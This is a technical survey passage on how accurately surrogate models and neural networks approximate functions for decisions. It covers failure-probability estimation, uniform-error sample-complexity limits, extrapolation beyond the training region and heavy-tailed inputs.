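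A bank that has only a uniform bound can estimate the slope over a wider step. The learned prices at x + h and x − h are each within ε of the true prices, so their difference divided by 2h is within ε/h of the same ratio for the true prices. If the true slope changes by at most M per euro, the true ratio is within Mh/2 of the true slope at x. The total error is therefore at most ε/h + Mh/2. For ε = 0.01 and M = 0.05, this bound is smallest at about h = 0.63 euros, where the estimated slope is wrong by at most 0.032.

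### Failure probabilities

Loads and materials vary, so often no affordable design is certain to be safe, and the designer can only limit the probability of failure. De, Maute and Doostan (2021), in *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients*, look for the layout of material in a structure that minimises the expected cost while keeping the failure probability below a set limit. Engineers usually describe failure by a function g of the random inputs Z that is negative when the system fails. For the wire, g could be 523 K minus the peak temperature.

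The simplest way to estimate the failure probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many random values of Z, runs the simulation on each and counts the failures. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) gives the rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least ten failures. For a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, that takes more than 300,000 simulations.

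Subset simulation needs fewer simulations. It would estimate this probability as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32, where each factor is the probability of reaching the next, more extreme level from the previous one. But according to *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (2020), it still takes at least thousands of simulations, which is generally too many to repeat for each candidate design. Sampling a surrogate takes much less computation.

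Li and Xiu argued that sampling a surrogate can give the wrong answer "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is". They gave two counterexamples:

- The function g is 0 everywhere, so the system never fails. The surrogate −1/N has a uniform error of only 1/N, but it predicts that the system always fails. The surrogate sin(kZ)/N gives a failure probability of about 1/2.
- Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and g is −1 for negative Z and 0 for positive Z. The true failure probability is 1/2. Polynomials of increasing degree bring the average error down to zero, but they keep oscillating around 0 on the right-hand side, so the estimate stays near 3/4.

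Both examples are artificial, but surrogates can also mislead in ordinary problems. Suppose Z has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when Z exceeds 4, so g = 4 − Z. A surrogate that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere moves the threshold to 3.9 or 4.1. The first row of the table shows the effect, and the other rows vary the error and the threshold.

| Failure when Z exceeds | Uniform error | True probability | Estimate if the threshold is too low | Estimate if the threshold is too high |
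|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ (+52%) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ (−35%) |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ (+4%) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (−4%) |
| 6 | 0.1 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ (+84%) | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (−46%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻²³ (+173%) | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁴ (−64%) |

If regulations allowed a failure probability of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a designer relying on an estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ would approve a system that exceeds the limit.

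However, the first two rows also show the estimate improving as the surrogate does, which seems to contradict Li and Xiu. The surrogate can misclassify an input only if its value and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which requires g(Z) to be within ε of 0. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) uses this to show that the error in the failure probability is at most the probability that g(Z) lies within ε of 0.

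As ε shrinks, this bound approaches the probability that g(Z) is exactly 0. That probability is 1 in one of Li and Xiu's counterexamples and 1/2 in the other. It is 0 in the normal example, and in any other problem with no probability mass on the threshold, so in these cases the estimate converges to the true value. "No matter how accurate" is therefore too strong as a general claim. Some later work repeats it without this qualification. For instance, Li and Stinis (2015) call direct sampling of a surrogate "fundamentally flawed" in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*.

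The weaker claim that no single level of accuracy is enough for every problem does hold in general. With the error fixed at 0.1, the relative error in the table keeps growing as failures become rarer. The absolute error can also be large. If manufacturing variation spreads a wire's peak temperature between 522 and 524 K, a surrogate accurate to within 2 K can give a failure probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

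The accuracy the surrogate needs therefore depends on the problem. Wagner and colleagues bound the relative error when g is a linear function of normally distributed inputs. In the example with a threshold of 4, their bound for a surrogate that never understates g is about 4.5 times the uniform error. A uniform error of 0.01 gives a bound of 4.5%, close to the largest possible error of 4.1%. They extend the analysis to failure regions without dents or holes, for systems governed by a common type of differential equation solved approximately on a grid.

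These results assume that the uniform bound holds in the failure region. A surrogate fitted to ordinary inputs may have been trained on few or no failures, and the flight-control paper warns that its accuracy in that region may not be guaranteed.

### Re-running the true model near the threshold

Li and Xiu's remedy is a hybrid method that uses the true model only where the surrogate might be on the wrong side of the threshold:

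1. Draw a large number of random inputs and evaluate the surrogate on each.
2. If the surrogate's value is within γ of 0, run the true model and use its answer.
3. Otherwise, trust the surrogate.

If γ is at least the uniform error, the method classifies every input correctly and gives the same estimate as running the true model on all of them. In the normal example with an error of 0.1 and γ = 0.1, only inputs between 3.8 and 4.2 can need the true model, and about 59 in a million draws fall in that range. The estimate still has sampling noise because a million draws contain only about 32 failures, give or take 6. Reducing this noise to about 2% takes 100 million draws, but at most about 5,900 runs of the true model.

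The method needs more runs of the true model when only the average error is bounded, because a small average error still allows large errors on rare inputs. Li and Xiu prove that the error in the failure probability stays below δ if γ exceeds the L^p error divided by δ^(1/p). Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.001, a hundred times smaller than the uniform error above, and δ is 10⁻⁶. Then γ has to be about 1 for this guarantee, and the true model must run on inputs between roughly 3 and 5, or about 1,350 in a million.

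In practice, one rarely knows either error, so Li and Xiu also propose an iterative version that needs no γ. It runs the true model on the inputs in batches, starting with those whose surrogate values are closest to 0, and stops when a batch no longer changes the estimate.

They tested this on a simple decay equation with an uncertain rate, using batches of 100. A million runs of the true model gave a failure probability of 0.003561. With a polynomial surrogate of degree 11, the iterative method reproduced this figure exactly after 300 runs. With degree 5, it stopped after 1,000 runs and was off by 0.0025, about 70% of the failure probability. A poor surrogate can misclassify inputs far from its own threshold, and the method may stop before it reaches them.

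Later work changed the surrogate, the stopping rule and the kind of problem. The failures in Li and Xiu's tests had probabilities from 0.004 to 0.65, so none was especially rare. *An efficient surrogate-based method for computing rare failure probability* (Li, Li and Xiu, 2011) extended the method to rare failures. Li and Stinis divided the input space into pieces, with more pieces where the system changes quickly, and fitted a low-degree polynomial to each. The resulting surrogate takes little computation to evaluate and can handle jumps. Casper and colleagues applied the iterative method to a chip package with 12 wires, two of which had uncertain lengths. De and colleagues used the version with a fixed γ as one of two ways to estimate failure probabilities while optimising a structure.

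Li, Feng and Wang (2023), in *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach*, used a neural network design called DeepONet as the surrogate and reported better results than with an ordinary network of similar size. Their version stops only after several batches have barely changed the estimate, which makes stopping too early less likely but still possible.

Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, try to run the true model even less often. They run it on a small, carefully chosen set of the inputs near the threshold, rather than on all of them, and fit a second surrogate to the results. This surrogate only has to be accurate in a narrow zone, and in their tests the first round of refinement already improved the estimate significantly. But because a surrogate now also classifies the inputs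 near the threshold, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to match the one from the true model.

Gaymann and colleagues set the width of the zone by multiplying the largest error they observe at sample points near the threshold by a safety factor. They found that if this width understates the error, the zone can miss part of the true threshold, which biases the estimated failure probability.

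## Can uniform accuracy be learned from samples?

The guarantees so far take the uniform error ε as given. In practice, people fit the approximator to finitely many known values of the true function. Whether this can produce a small uniform error depends on what they know about the function between the samples.

### Spikes between samples

Suppose the true function is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and a network's output is also 0 except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.000002. The mean absolute error is one in a million, but the uniform error is 1. If an engineer tests the network at 1,000 random inputs, the chance that any of them lands on the spike is about 0.2%. The same problem arises if the true function has the spike and the network does not.

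A limit on the slope of the error rules out spikes this narrow. Suppose the error changes by at most L per unit of distance (an L-Lipschitz error) and reaches h at some input. At a distance r from that input it is still at least h − Lr, so it fills at least a cone of height h and radius h/L. In d dimensions the volume of this cone is proportional to h·(h/L)^d. If the cone fits inside the unit cube, the mean error δ over the cube is at least this volume. Up to a constant, h is therefore at most

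(L^d · δ)^(1/(d+1)),

and an error shaped exactly like the cone reaches this limit. The table shows what it allows, leaving out the constants.

| Number of inputs d | Largest error if δ = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1 | Largest error if δ = 10⁻⁶ and L = 10 | Mean error needed for a largest error of 0.01 if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 10⁻²⁰ |

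With the constants included, the 0.25 for nine inputs becomes 0.28 for a cone in the middle of the cube and 0.52 for one in a corner. A mean error of one in a million therefore allows a uniform error of at least 0.25, which makes the 2ε bound on the decision loss at least 0.5. A mean error of 10⁻²⁰ would rule out a uniform error this large, but it is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

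This formula uses the slope of the error, which can be as large as the slopes of the true function and the network added together. Even if the true function is known to be smooth, one still has to check that the network is smooth too.

### The theory-to-practice gap

In *The Gap between Theory and Practice in Function Approximation with Deep Neural Networks*, Adcock and Dexter (2021) compared the errors of trained networks with the rates that approximation theory allows. According to the summary in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021), common training algorithms generally do not achieve these rates. Adcock and Dexter called this the theory-to-practice gap.

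Grohs and Voigtlaender then proved that no better training algorithm can close the gap. They consider functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that, for every n, some network of rectified linear units (ReLU network) with n nonzero weights can approximate with a uniform error of at most n^(−α). If α is 2, for example, 1,000 weights are enough for an error of one in a million. But any algorithm that learns such functions from samples needs on the order of ε^(−d) samples to guarantee a uniform error of ε, however large α is. With ten inputs and an error of one in a million, that is on the order of 10⁶⁰ samples. If the number of layers is unlimited, the guaranteed error does not fall like any fixed power of the number of samples.

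The gap is smaller for the root-mean-square error. When α is large, the error of some methods falls almost as fast as 1/√m in any dimension, where m is the number of samples. A hundred times as much data then cuts the error by a factor of about ten. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) studies the gap for average errors of this kind, including for neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another.

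Polynomials have no such gap. If polynomial approximations of a class of functions improve quickly as the number of coefficients grows, then some algorithm can recover those functions from samples at the same rate.

Grohs and Voigtlaender write that their findings "disqualify deep learning based methods for problems where high uniform accuracy is desired". They limit this conclusion to cases where one knows only that networks approximate the function well. An engineer usually knows more, such as a limit on how steeply flood damage can rise with the surge.

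### How many samples a ReLU network needs

The 2021 result describes how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks, but gives no figure for any particular ε. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, supply explicit figures. They assume that the target is itself a ReLU network, as when someone tries to copy a network by querying it. Suppose it has d inputs, ℓ ≥ 3 layers, up to 3d units per layer, and no weight or threshold larger than c in size. An algorithm that recovers every such network to within ε from m samples needs

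m ≥ [c^ℓ · (3d)^(ℓ−1) / (1536 · d · ε)]^d.

For ε = 1/1024, the bound simplifies to 2^d · c^(dℓ) · (3d)^(d(ℓ−2)). With 15 inputs, weights of up to 2 and seven layers, it is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, although the network has only about 11,000 parameters. Even for a seven-layer network of this kind with one input and 70 parameters, the bound is 62,208 samples.

The proof hides a spike where the algorithm has no samples:

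1. *Build a spike.* With one input, the function ½·max(0, x − y + 1/M) − max(0, x − y) rises from 0 at y − 1/M to a peak at y and then falls. Another rectified linear unit cuts off the negative part, which leaves a spike of width 2/M. With several inputs, the network adds one such function per input and subtracts a constant, so that the result is positive only where every input is close to the peak.
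2. *Make it taller.* Each later layer can multiply the height by up to c times the number of units in the layer. With weights of 2 and 45 units, that is a factor of 90 per layer.
3. *Hide it.* Divide the cube into more than m equal cells. At least one cell contains no sample, and the spike goes there.
4. *Compare.* All the sampled values are 0, as they would be if the spike pointed downwards. The algorithm has the same data in both cases and returns the same answer, so its error in one of the two cases is at least the height of the spike.

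The cell width shrinks like m^(−1/d), and the spike's height shrinks in proportion to that width. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, or 32,768 times as many with 15 inputs.

Choosing each sample based on earlier results does not help, because every result is 0 and so does not show where to sample next. Choosing samples at random improves the bound only by a constant factor, since one can use enough cells that at least half of them contain no samples. Recording slopes as well as values does not help either, because the function is flat around every sample.

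### What drives the bound

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on ε, the weight limit and the number of layers. It differs from the lower bound by a factor that depends on the dimension, and they conjecture that neither bound is optimal. The algorithm behind the upper bound samples the function on a grid and predicts the value at the nearest grid point. With K grid points along each axis, the error is at most √d/(2K) times the function's steepest slope. For a slope of at most 1 and an error of 0.01, two inputs require about 5,000 samples and nine inputs about 4 × 10¹⁹. Knowing that the target is a network therefore does little to reduce the number of samples needed, compared with knowing only how steep it can be.

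Steepness also explains much of the figure of 10¹⁶⁰. By the paper's estimate, the networks in that example could have slopes of up to about 4 × 10¹². Recovering a function that steep to within a thousandth is extremely demanding, and few payoffs in practice are nearly as steep.

The bound falls quickly as the limits on the weights tighten. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 4, and so do the squared thresholds, the bound for 15 inputs and seven layers drops to about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples. If each sum is at most 1, the bound is below one sample and becomes informative only for errors below about 1/11,500. Berner and colleagues note that with stronger restrictions on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very fine accuracies.

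The root-mean-square error is much easier to control, because a narrow spike adds almost nothing to it. Berner and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed to control this error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The methods behind this result pick the network that fits the data best, and finding that network may take an infeasible amount of computation.

### What happened in 8,640 training runs

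Berner and colleagues then tested ordinary training. They generated 40 target networks with one input and 40 with three, each with five layers of 32 units and random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained other networks to copy these targets from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 random samples. They did 8,640 runs, varying the number of inputs, the network width, the batch size and the random seed. They estimated each error from about 17 million fresh inputs.

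The largest error stayed well above the average errors. With one input, it also seemed to stop improving as the number of samples grew. For the hardest target with 100 samples, the best training method gave:

| Measure of error | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.00024 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.00039 |
| Largest error | 0.0027 |

The largest error came from spikes in the target network that lay between samples, as in the proof.

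These results are much better than the worst case. For networks of this size with one input, the theorem implies that any algorithm using 100 samples has an expected largest error of at least 0.21 on some target, about 80 times the error found in the experiment. Random targets are evidently easier than the ones built for the proof. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and leave open whether poor performance is typical.

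Large errors also occur on target functions not designed to be difficult. In a separate example from the paper, a 22-layer network trained on 1,000 samples of the smooth function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) had a mean error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, about 70 times the mean. If an error of about 0.2 could change the decision, the mean alone would not reveal the risk.

### Functions that cannot hide a spike

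The negative results depend on classes of functions that contain narrow spikes. Other classes exclude them.

In the simplest case, the true and learned functions are both linear. Dong and Ma (2023) show in *Toward L∞ Recovery of Nonlinear Functions* that the largest error is then at most a fixed multiple of the root-mean-square error. The multiple depends on how evenly the data cover the input directions. For data spread uniformly over a sphere centred on the origin, it is √d, where d is the number of input variables. With nine input variables, the largest error is therefore at most three times the root-mean-square error.

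A polynomial in one variable of degree below m also cannot have a spike that m samples miss, because those samples determine it exactly. If the samples are noisy, the error between them depends on where they lie. For a polynomial of degree 20 and 21 evenly spaced samples, the error between samples can be about 11,000 times the largest error at the samples. If the samples are at Chebyshev points, which cluster towards the ends of the interval, the factor is below 3.

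Noise also raises the number of samples needed to learn polynomials in many yes-or-no variables. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies these polynomials as surrogates for expensive functions in optimisation. For n variables and degree at most k, a small uniform error takes on the order of n^(k+1) noisy samples, while exact recovery without noise takes on the order of n^k. With 20 variables and degree 2, that is 8,000 samples compared with 400, leaving out constants, and both are far below the roughly one million possible inputs.

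If only s terms of the polynomial are nonzero, with s no larger than n, the numbers of samples are ns² with noise and ns without. The user still has to know that the true function has this form. Restricting the class can also make the approximation worse. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, show that the limited variety that makes a class of networks learnable can also give it a large average error on most targets.

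Results for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the sampled ones, are mixed. Berner and colleagues cite work by Pozharska and Ullrich (2022) showing that samples are enough for good uniform approximation rates in suitable kernel spaces. But Dong and Ma note that for the widely used radial basis function kernel, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The functions in that kernel's space are smooth, but some are still spiky.

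### Random smooth functions

Dong and Ma's main result concerns typical functions rather than worst-case ones. They draw the true function from a Gaussian random field, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The inputs lie on a sphere, and any reasonable function on a sphere is a sum of components of increasing degree, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies.

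High-degree components can peak far above their root-mean-square value. With ten-dimensional inputs, the peak can be 261 times that value at degree 10 and 2,308 times at degree 20. But such peaks require many waves to line up at one point, which rarely happens by chance. Dong and Ma prove that for a random function, the ratio of peak to root-mean-square value is very likely to be at most a constant times d·√(ln k), where d is the input dimension and k is the degree. Going from degree 10 to degree 20 raises this bound by only 14%.

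If the high-degree components also shrink fast enough, they are small everywhere. An algorithm can then ignore them and estimate only the low-degree part, which takes a number of samples polynomial in the number of inputs.

Whether this helps a decision-maker depends on how closely the payoff resembles a random field. Flood damage that rises abruptly where a dyke overflows does not resemble one, and samples that miss the rise will not reveal it. The guarantee also holds only with high probability over the draw of the function, so it does not cover a function chosen by an adversary.

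### Training against the worst nearby input

One can also change how the network learns, rather than assume that spikes are unlikely. Ordinary training compares each observed output with the network's prediction at the same input. Adversarial training, developed to protect networks against tiny malicious changes to their inputs, compares each observed output with the worst prediction in a small cube around that input. A spike inside the cube therefore raises the training loss even if no sample lies on it.

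*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) proves that the ordinary version of this method does not reliably converge to the true function, even with unlimited data. This is because it compares the output observed at one input with predictions at nearby inputs, where the true value may differ. Imaizumi's correction first estimates the outputs at those nearby inputs, for example by averaging the closest observations, and then trains the network to match those estimates. With suitable estimates, the uniform error falls at the best rate that any method can guarantee for functions of a given smoothness.

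That rate can still be slow. If we know only a limit on the slope of a function with d inputs, the best guaranteed error from n noisy observations falls roughly like n^(−1/(d+2)). With nine inputs, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. If the function has as many bounded derivatives as it has inputs, the rate improves to roughly n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

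The proof requires the data to cover the whole cube, with no region where inputs are arbitrarily rare. A storm-surge record fails this condition in practice, because it contains few or no surges near the top of the range.

### Spikes that leave a trace

The spike proof relies on the kink in the rectified linear unit, which lets a network be exactly 0 everywhere outside a small region. Networks built on the smooth function tanh cannot do this, because if such a network is constant on any part of an interval, it is constant on all of it. A spike in a tanh network therefore has some effect on almost every sample.

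Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, use this to prove a much more favourable result. It covers tanh networks of a fixed design with P parameters, excluding degenerate ones, such as those with duplicate or disconnected units. For almost any choice of 2P + 1 sample points, the largest difference between two such networks anywhere in the region is at most a constant times their largest difference at the samples. The same constant holds for all pairs of networks in a given compact set of parameters. Fitting the samples closely therefore gives a network whose uniform error is within a constant factor of the best possible in that set, for any continuous target function.

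The difficulty is the size of the constant, which Grohs and Trödler acknowledge can be large. A small example shows how large. The function

tanh(k(x − y) + 1) − tanh(k(x − y) − 1)

is a spike centred on y, and a larger k makes it narrower. A network with two hidden units can represent it. Such a network has seven parameters, so the theorem calls for 15 samples. Wherever these lie between 0 and 1, some point is at least 1/32 away from all of them. Put the spike there, and compare this network with one whose spike is half as high. If k is 100, the two networks differ at the peak by at least 55 times as much as at any sample. If k is 1,000, the factor is at least 10²⁶.

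A computer that stores about 16 significant digits cannot detect a trace that faint. In an earlier paper, *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026), Grohs and Trödler considered algorithms that receive only rounded values of the target. Under certain assumptions about the design and the weights, no such algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times m^(−1/p) from m samples, where p is the exponent in the average error. Ten times as many samples reduce this lower bound tenfold when p = 1, but by only about a fifth when p = 10, where large errors dominate the average. The bound holds up to a number of samples that can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

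So with tanh units, a modest number of samples can be enough if the values are exact and the weights are small enough to keep the constant small. With large weights and rounded values, narrow spikes are again practically undetectable.

### Good networks that no algorithm finds

Even when the samples contain enough information, an algorithm still has to compute the network from them. Imaizumi assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which ordinary training may not do. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard methods converge to the right weights, but only if they start close to those weights and the data are exact.

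*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a forum post on learning theory, describes fractal-like functions that deep networks can represent efficiently but do not learn in practice, though it notes that these constructions are unusual. Berner and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues (2022) that, if certain unproven conjectures from cryptography hold, no efficient algorithm can learn certain ReLU networks of moderate size, even to a small mean squared error.

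Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) found a barrier that does not depend on such conjectures or on running time. In *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, they study problems such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. A computer can read the data for these problems to as many digits as the user likes, but never exactly. For any number of digits K above 2, they construct well-behaved problems for which:

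- An accurate and stable network exists, but no training algorithm can compute one correct to K digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 1 digits, but any algorithm that does so needs an unlimited amount of training data.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 2 digits from a small amount of data.

Not every problem has such a barrier, and Colbrook and colleagues give conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network of a given accuracy. A barrier at the tenth digit does not affect a decision that needs only two, but if the decision needs three digits and the barrier lies at the third, neither more data nor a better training method will help.

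## What happens to inputs outside the region the theorem covers?

The classical approximation theorems guarantee accuracy only on a compact set, and the approximator can behave in any way outside it. Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, points out that the theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input.

### How polynomials and networks continue

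How an approximator behaves outside the region depends on the functions it is built from. For polynomials, the worst case is known exactly. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. Outside the interval, it grows faster than any other polynomial of degree 10 that stays within these limits, and at x = 1.5 it equals about 7,563.

Adding 0.001·T₁₀ to any polynomial of degree 10 changes its value by at most 0.001 on [−1, 1], but by 7.56 at x = 1.5 and by 262 at x = 2. Two polynomials of degree 20 that are within 0.001 of each other on [−1, 1] can differ by as much as about 114,000 at x = 1.5. Raising the degree is the usual way to make a polynomial more accurate inside the interval, but it also allows much larger errors outside.

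The output of a network of rectified linear units grows at most linearly along any ray from the origin, because it bends finitely many times and then follows a straight line. Suppose a network approximates x² on [0, 10] and then continues with slope 20, the slope of x² at 10. At x = 100 it gives 100 + 20 · 90 = 1,900, while the true value is 10,000.

Uniform accuracy on [0, 10] does not guarantee the slope of 20. If the network is accurate to within 0.01 and its last bend is at 9.999, the slope after that bend can be anything from about 0 to 40. The prediction at x = 100 can then be anywhere from about 100 to 3,700.

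In a sigmoid network, every unit tends to a constant far from the origin, so the output levels off. The table compares the three families on the same task.

| Approximation of x² on [0, 10] | Value at x = 20 | Value at x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 400 | 10,000 |
| Rectified linear network that continues with slope 20 | 300 | 1,900 |
| Sigmoid network that levels off at 100 | 100 | 100 |
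| Polynomial of degree 10, accurate to within 0.001 on [0, 10] | Wrong by up to 22,620 | Wrong by up to 3 trillion |

Whether extrapolation errors matter depends on the decision. They are most dangerous when an extreme input requires an action that no past input required. Suppose past surges never caused more than 20 million euros in damage, and the damage formula levels off there. The operator of the storm-surge barrier will still close it in an unprecedented storm, because closing it costs only 1 million. But suppose the operator can also evacuate the coast for 50 million, which is worthwhile only if the damage would exceed that. An operator who relies on the formula will never evacuate, however high the surge.

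### Covering almost every input

Even a larger region that contains almost every input may be too small. Suppose the size of an insurance claim, in thousands of euros, follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 and minimum 1. The probability that a claim exceeds x is then x^(−1.5). This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that this probability falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

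The region below 100 contains 99.9% of claims but leaves out 10% of the expected loss. The mean claim is 3, and claims above x contribute 3/√x to it, which is 0.3 when x is 100. To leave out only 1%, the region would have to extend to 10,000 and contain 99.9999% of claims. If claims followed an exponential distribution instead, a region containing 99.9% of them would leave out only 0.8% of the expected loss.

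Suppose an insurer's network predicts claims perfectly up to 100 but predicts 100 for every larger claim. The mean predicted claim is 2.8, while the mean actual claim is 3. If the insurer charges 2.9 per policy, it expects a profit of 0.1 but loses 0.1 on average. Past data may not reveal the problem, because there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 claims exceeds 100.

### Functions that networks can match everywhere

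Van Nuland proves that networks with one hidden layer can approximate, to within ε at every input, any continuous function that vanishes at infinity, meaning that it tends to 0 as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The inputs need not lie in a compact set. The result covers most common activation functions, including sigmoids and the rectified linear unit.

This is surprising when there are two or more inputs. A hidden unit's output varies along only one direction in the input space, so it can at best form a ridge that runs to infinity at a constant height. No finite network made of such ridges vanishes in every direction unless it is 0 everywhere. The proof uses many low ridges that cross near the origin, where their heights add up. Far away, any point lies on only one or two of them, so the output there is about as small as a single ridge, and the ridges become lower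 as their number increases.

Many ordinary functions cannot be uniformly approximated over the whole real line. van Nuland gives sin x and e^x as examples, unless the activation function is designed specially for them. A sigmoid network with one input eventually levels off, while sin x keeps moving between −1 and 1, so the uniform error is at least 1. A rectified linear network eventually becomes a straight line, so its uniform error for sin x is also at least 1. Its uniform error for e^x is infinite, because e^x outgrows every straight line.

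Polynomials are even more limited. If the difference between two polynomials is bounded on the whole real line, it is constant. So the only functions that polynomials can approximate arbitrarily well on the whole line are polynomials themselves.

Depth also matters on an unbounded domain. Suppose a town floods only when both the sea and the river are high, and the damage is then 1 unit. Let x and y be the logarithms of the sea level and river flow, so both can take any value. Let the damage rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

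A sigmoid network with one hidden layer cannot match the damage function everywhere. Far from the origin in almost any direction, each hidden unit is close to 0 or 1, and in the opposite direction it is close to the other value. The sum of the network's outputs at two opposite points therefore approaches the same value for almost every pair of directions as the points move outward. The damage sums to 1 for "both high" and "both low", but to 0 for "only the sea high" and "only the river high". A single value must differ from one of these sums by at least 1/2, so the network must be wrong by at least 1/4 somewhere.

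A network with a second hidden layer can combine the two conditions. Van Nuland proves that for every distance d, some network with two hidden layers differs from every network with one hidden layer by at least d at some input. On a compact set, however, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

When uniform accuracy over all of space is possible, the 2ε bound on decision loss holds for every input. This can be possible for payoffs that vanish at infinity, but extreme inputs hardly matter for those payoffs. Flood damage and insurance claims keep growing as inputs become more extreme, so users usually have to accept a weaker kind of accuracy for them.

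### Errors that may grow with the input

One weaker measure divides the error by a weight that grows with the input. Neufeld and Schmocker use the largest value of

|f̂(x) − f(x)| / (1 + |x|)^γ

over all inputs, where γ > 0 sets how fast the error may grow. They prove that networks with one hidden layer can make this weighted error as small as one likes if the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. Both the activation function and the true function must grow more slowly than the weight. A payoff that grows in proportion to x therefore needs a γ above 1, and so does the rectified linear unit.

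A function that grows more slowly than the weight tends to zero at infinity when divided by the weight. The proof then resembles Cybenko's argument by contradiction. Neufeld and Schmocker credit an earlier result to Cuchiero and colleagues, who used weighted norms for networks whose inputs can be infinite-dimensional, such as whole curves. Their own theorem also covers the accuracy of derivatives.

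A small weighted error can still be a large error. The table shows what a weighted error of 0.001 allows.

| Input x | Largest error if γ = 1.2 | Largest error if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1,002 |

If the true payoff is x, the error at x = 1,000 is at most 0.4% of the payoff when γ = 1.2, but can be as large as the payoff when γ = 2.

The same proof as for the 2ε bound shows that the decision loss at x is at most 2ε(1 + |x|)^γ. This bound is useful only if the gaps between the payoffs grow about as fast as the weight (1 + |x|)^γ. Suppose the best action's payoff exceeds the second best's by x. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 2, the bound exceeds this margin once x is above about 500, so it no longer guarantees the right choice for the inputs where a mistake loses the most payoff.

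The weight also has to suit the distribution of inputs. If x is an insurance claim drawn from the Pareto distribution above, the expected decision loss is at most 13ε when γ = 1.2. When γ = 2, the bound is infinite because the mean of the squared claim is infinite.

The same condition applies to the average error over an unbounded region. Neufeld and Schmocker's theorem covers the L^p error if the mean of (1 + |x|)^(γp) is finite. For the Pareto claims, this mean is finite only if γp is below 1.5. Rectified linear networks need γ above 1, so the theorem covers their mean absolute error (p = 1) but not their mean squared error (p = 2). Their mean squared error on these claims is in fact infinite if the network's final slope is even slightly wrong.

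These theorems also prove only that a suitable network exists. Samples contain no information about how the payoff grows beyond the largest observed input, so the user has to get that information from another source.

### Generating heavy-tailed outcomes

Some networks generate random outcomes, such as possible claims, instead of predicting a single value. They turn random noise Z, often drawn from a normal distribution, into an outcome G(Z).

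If G is a rectified linear network, its output changes by at most some constant L per unit of noise, so an outcome above x requires noise of size at least (x − |G(0)|)/L. If the noise is normal, the probability of such an outcome falls faster than any exponential as x grows, whatever the network's weights. The network therefore cannot reproduce a Pareto tail of outcomes, and a sigmoid network cannot even produce unbounded outcomes.

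The shortfall can be large even if the network is perfect for 99.9% of the noise. Suppose it reproduces the Pareto claims exactly up to 100 and then continues in a straight line with the correct slope at that point. The claim size exceeded by one outcome in a million should be 10,000, but in the network's output it is about 470.

One remedy is to feed the network heavy-tailed noise. A rectified linear network is linear for large enough inputs, so if its final slope is not 0, its outputs have the same Pareto exponent as its noise. Another remedy is to generate the logarithm of the claim and then exponentiate it. If Z is exponential with mean 1, then exp(Z/1.5) has exactly the required Pareto distribution, with exponent 1.5.

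Both remedies need information about the tail that the bulk of the data may not supply. With the second remedy, a network that learns a slope of 0.6 instead of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 generates claims with a mean of 2.5 instead of 3, and a slope of 1 makes the mean infinite.

### Weather models that never saw a strong cyclone

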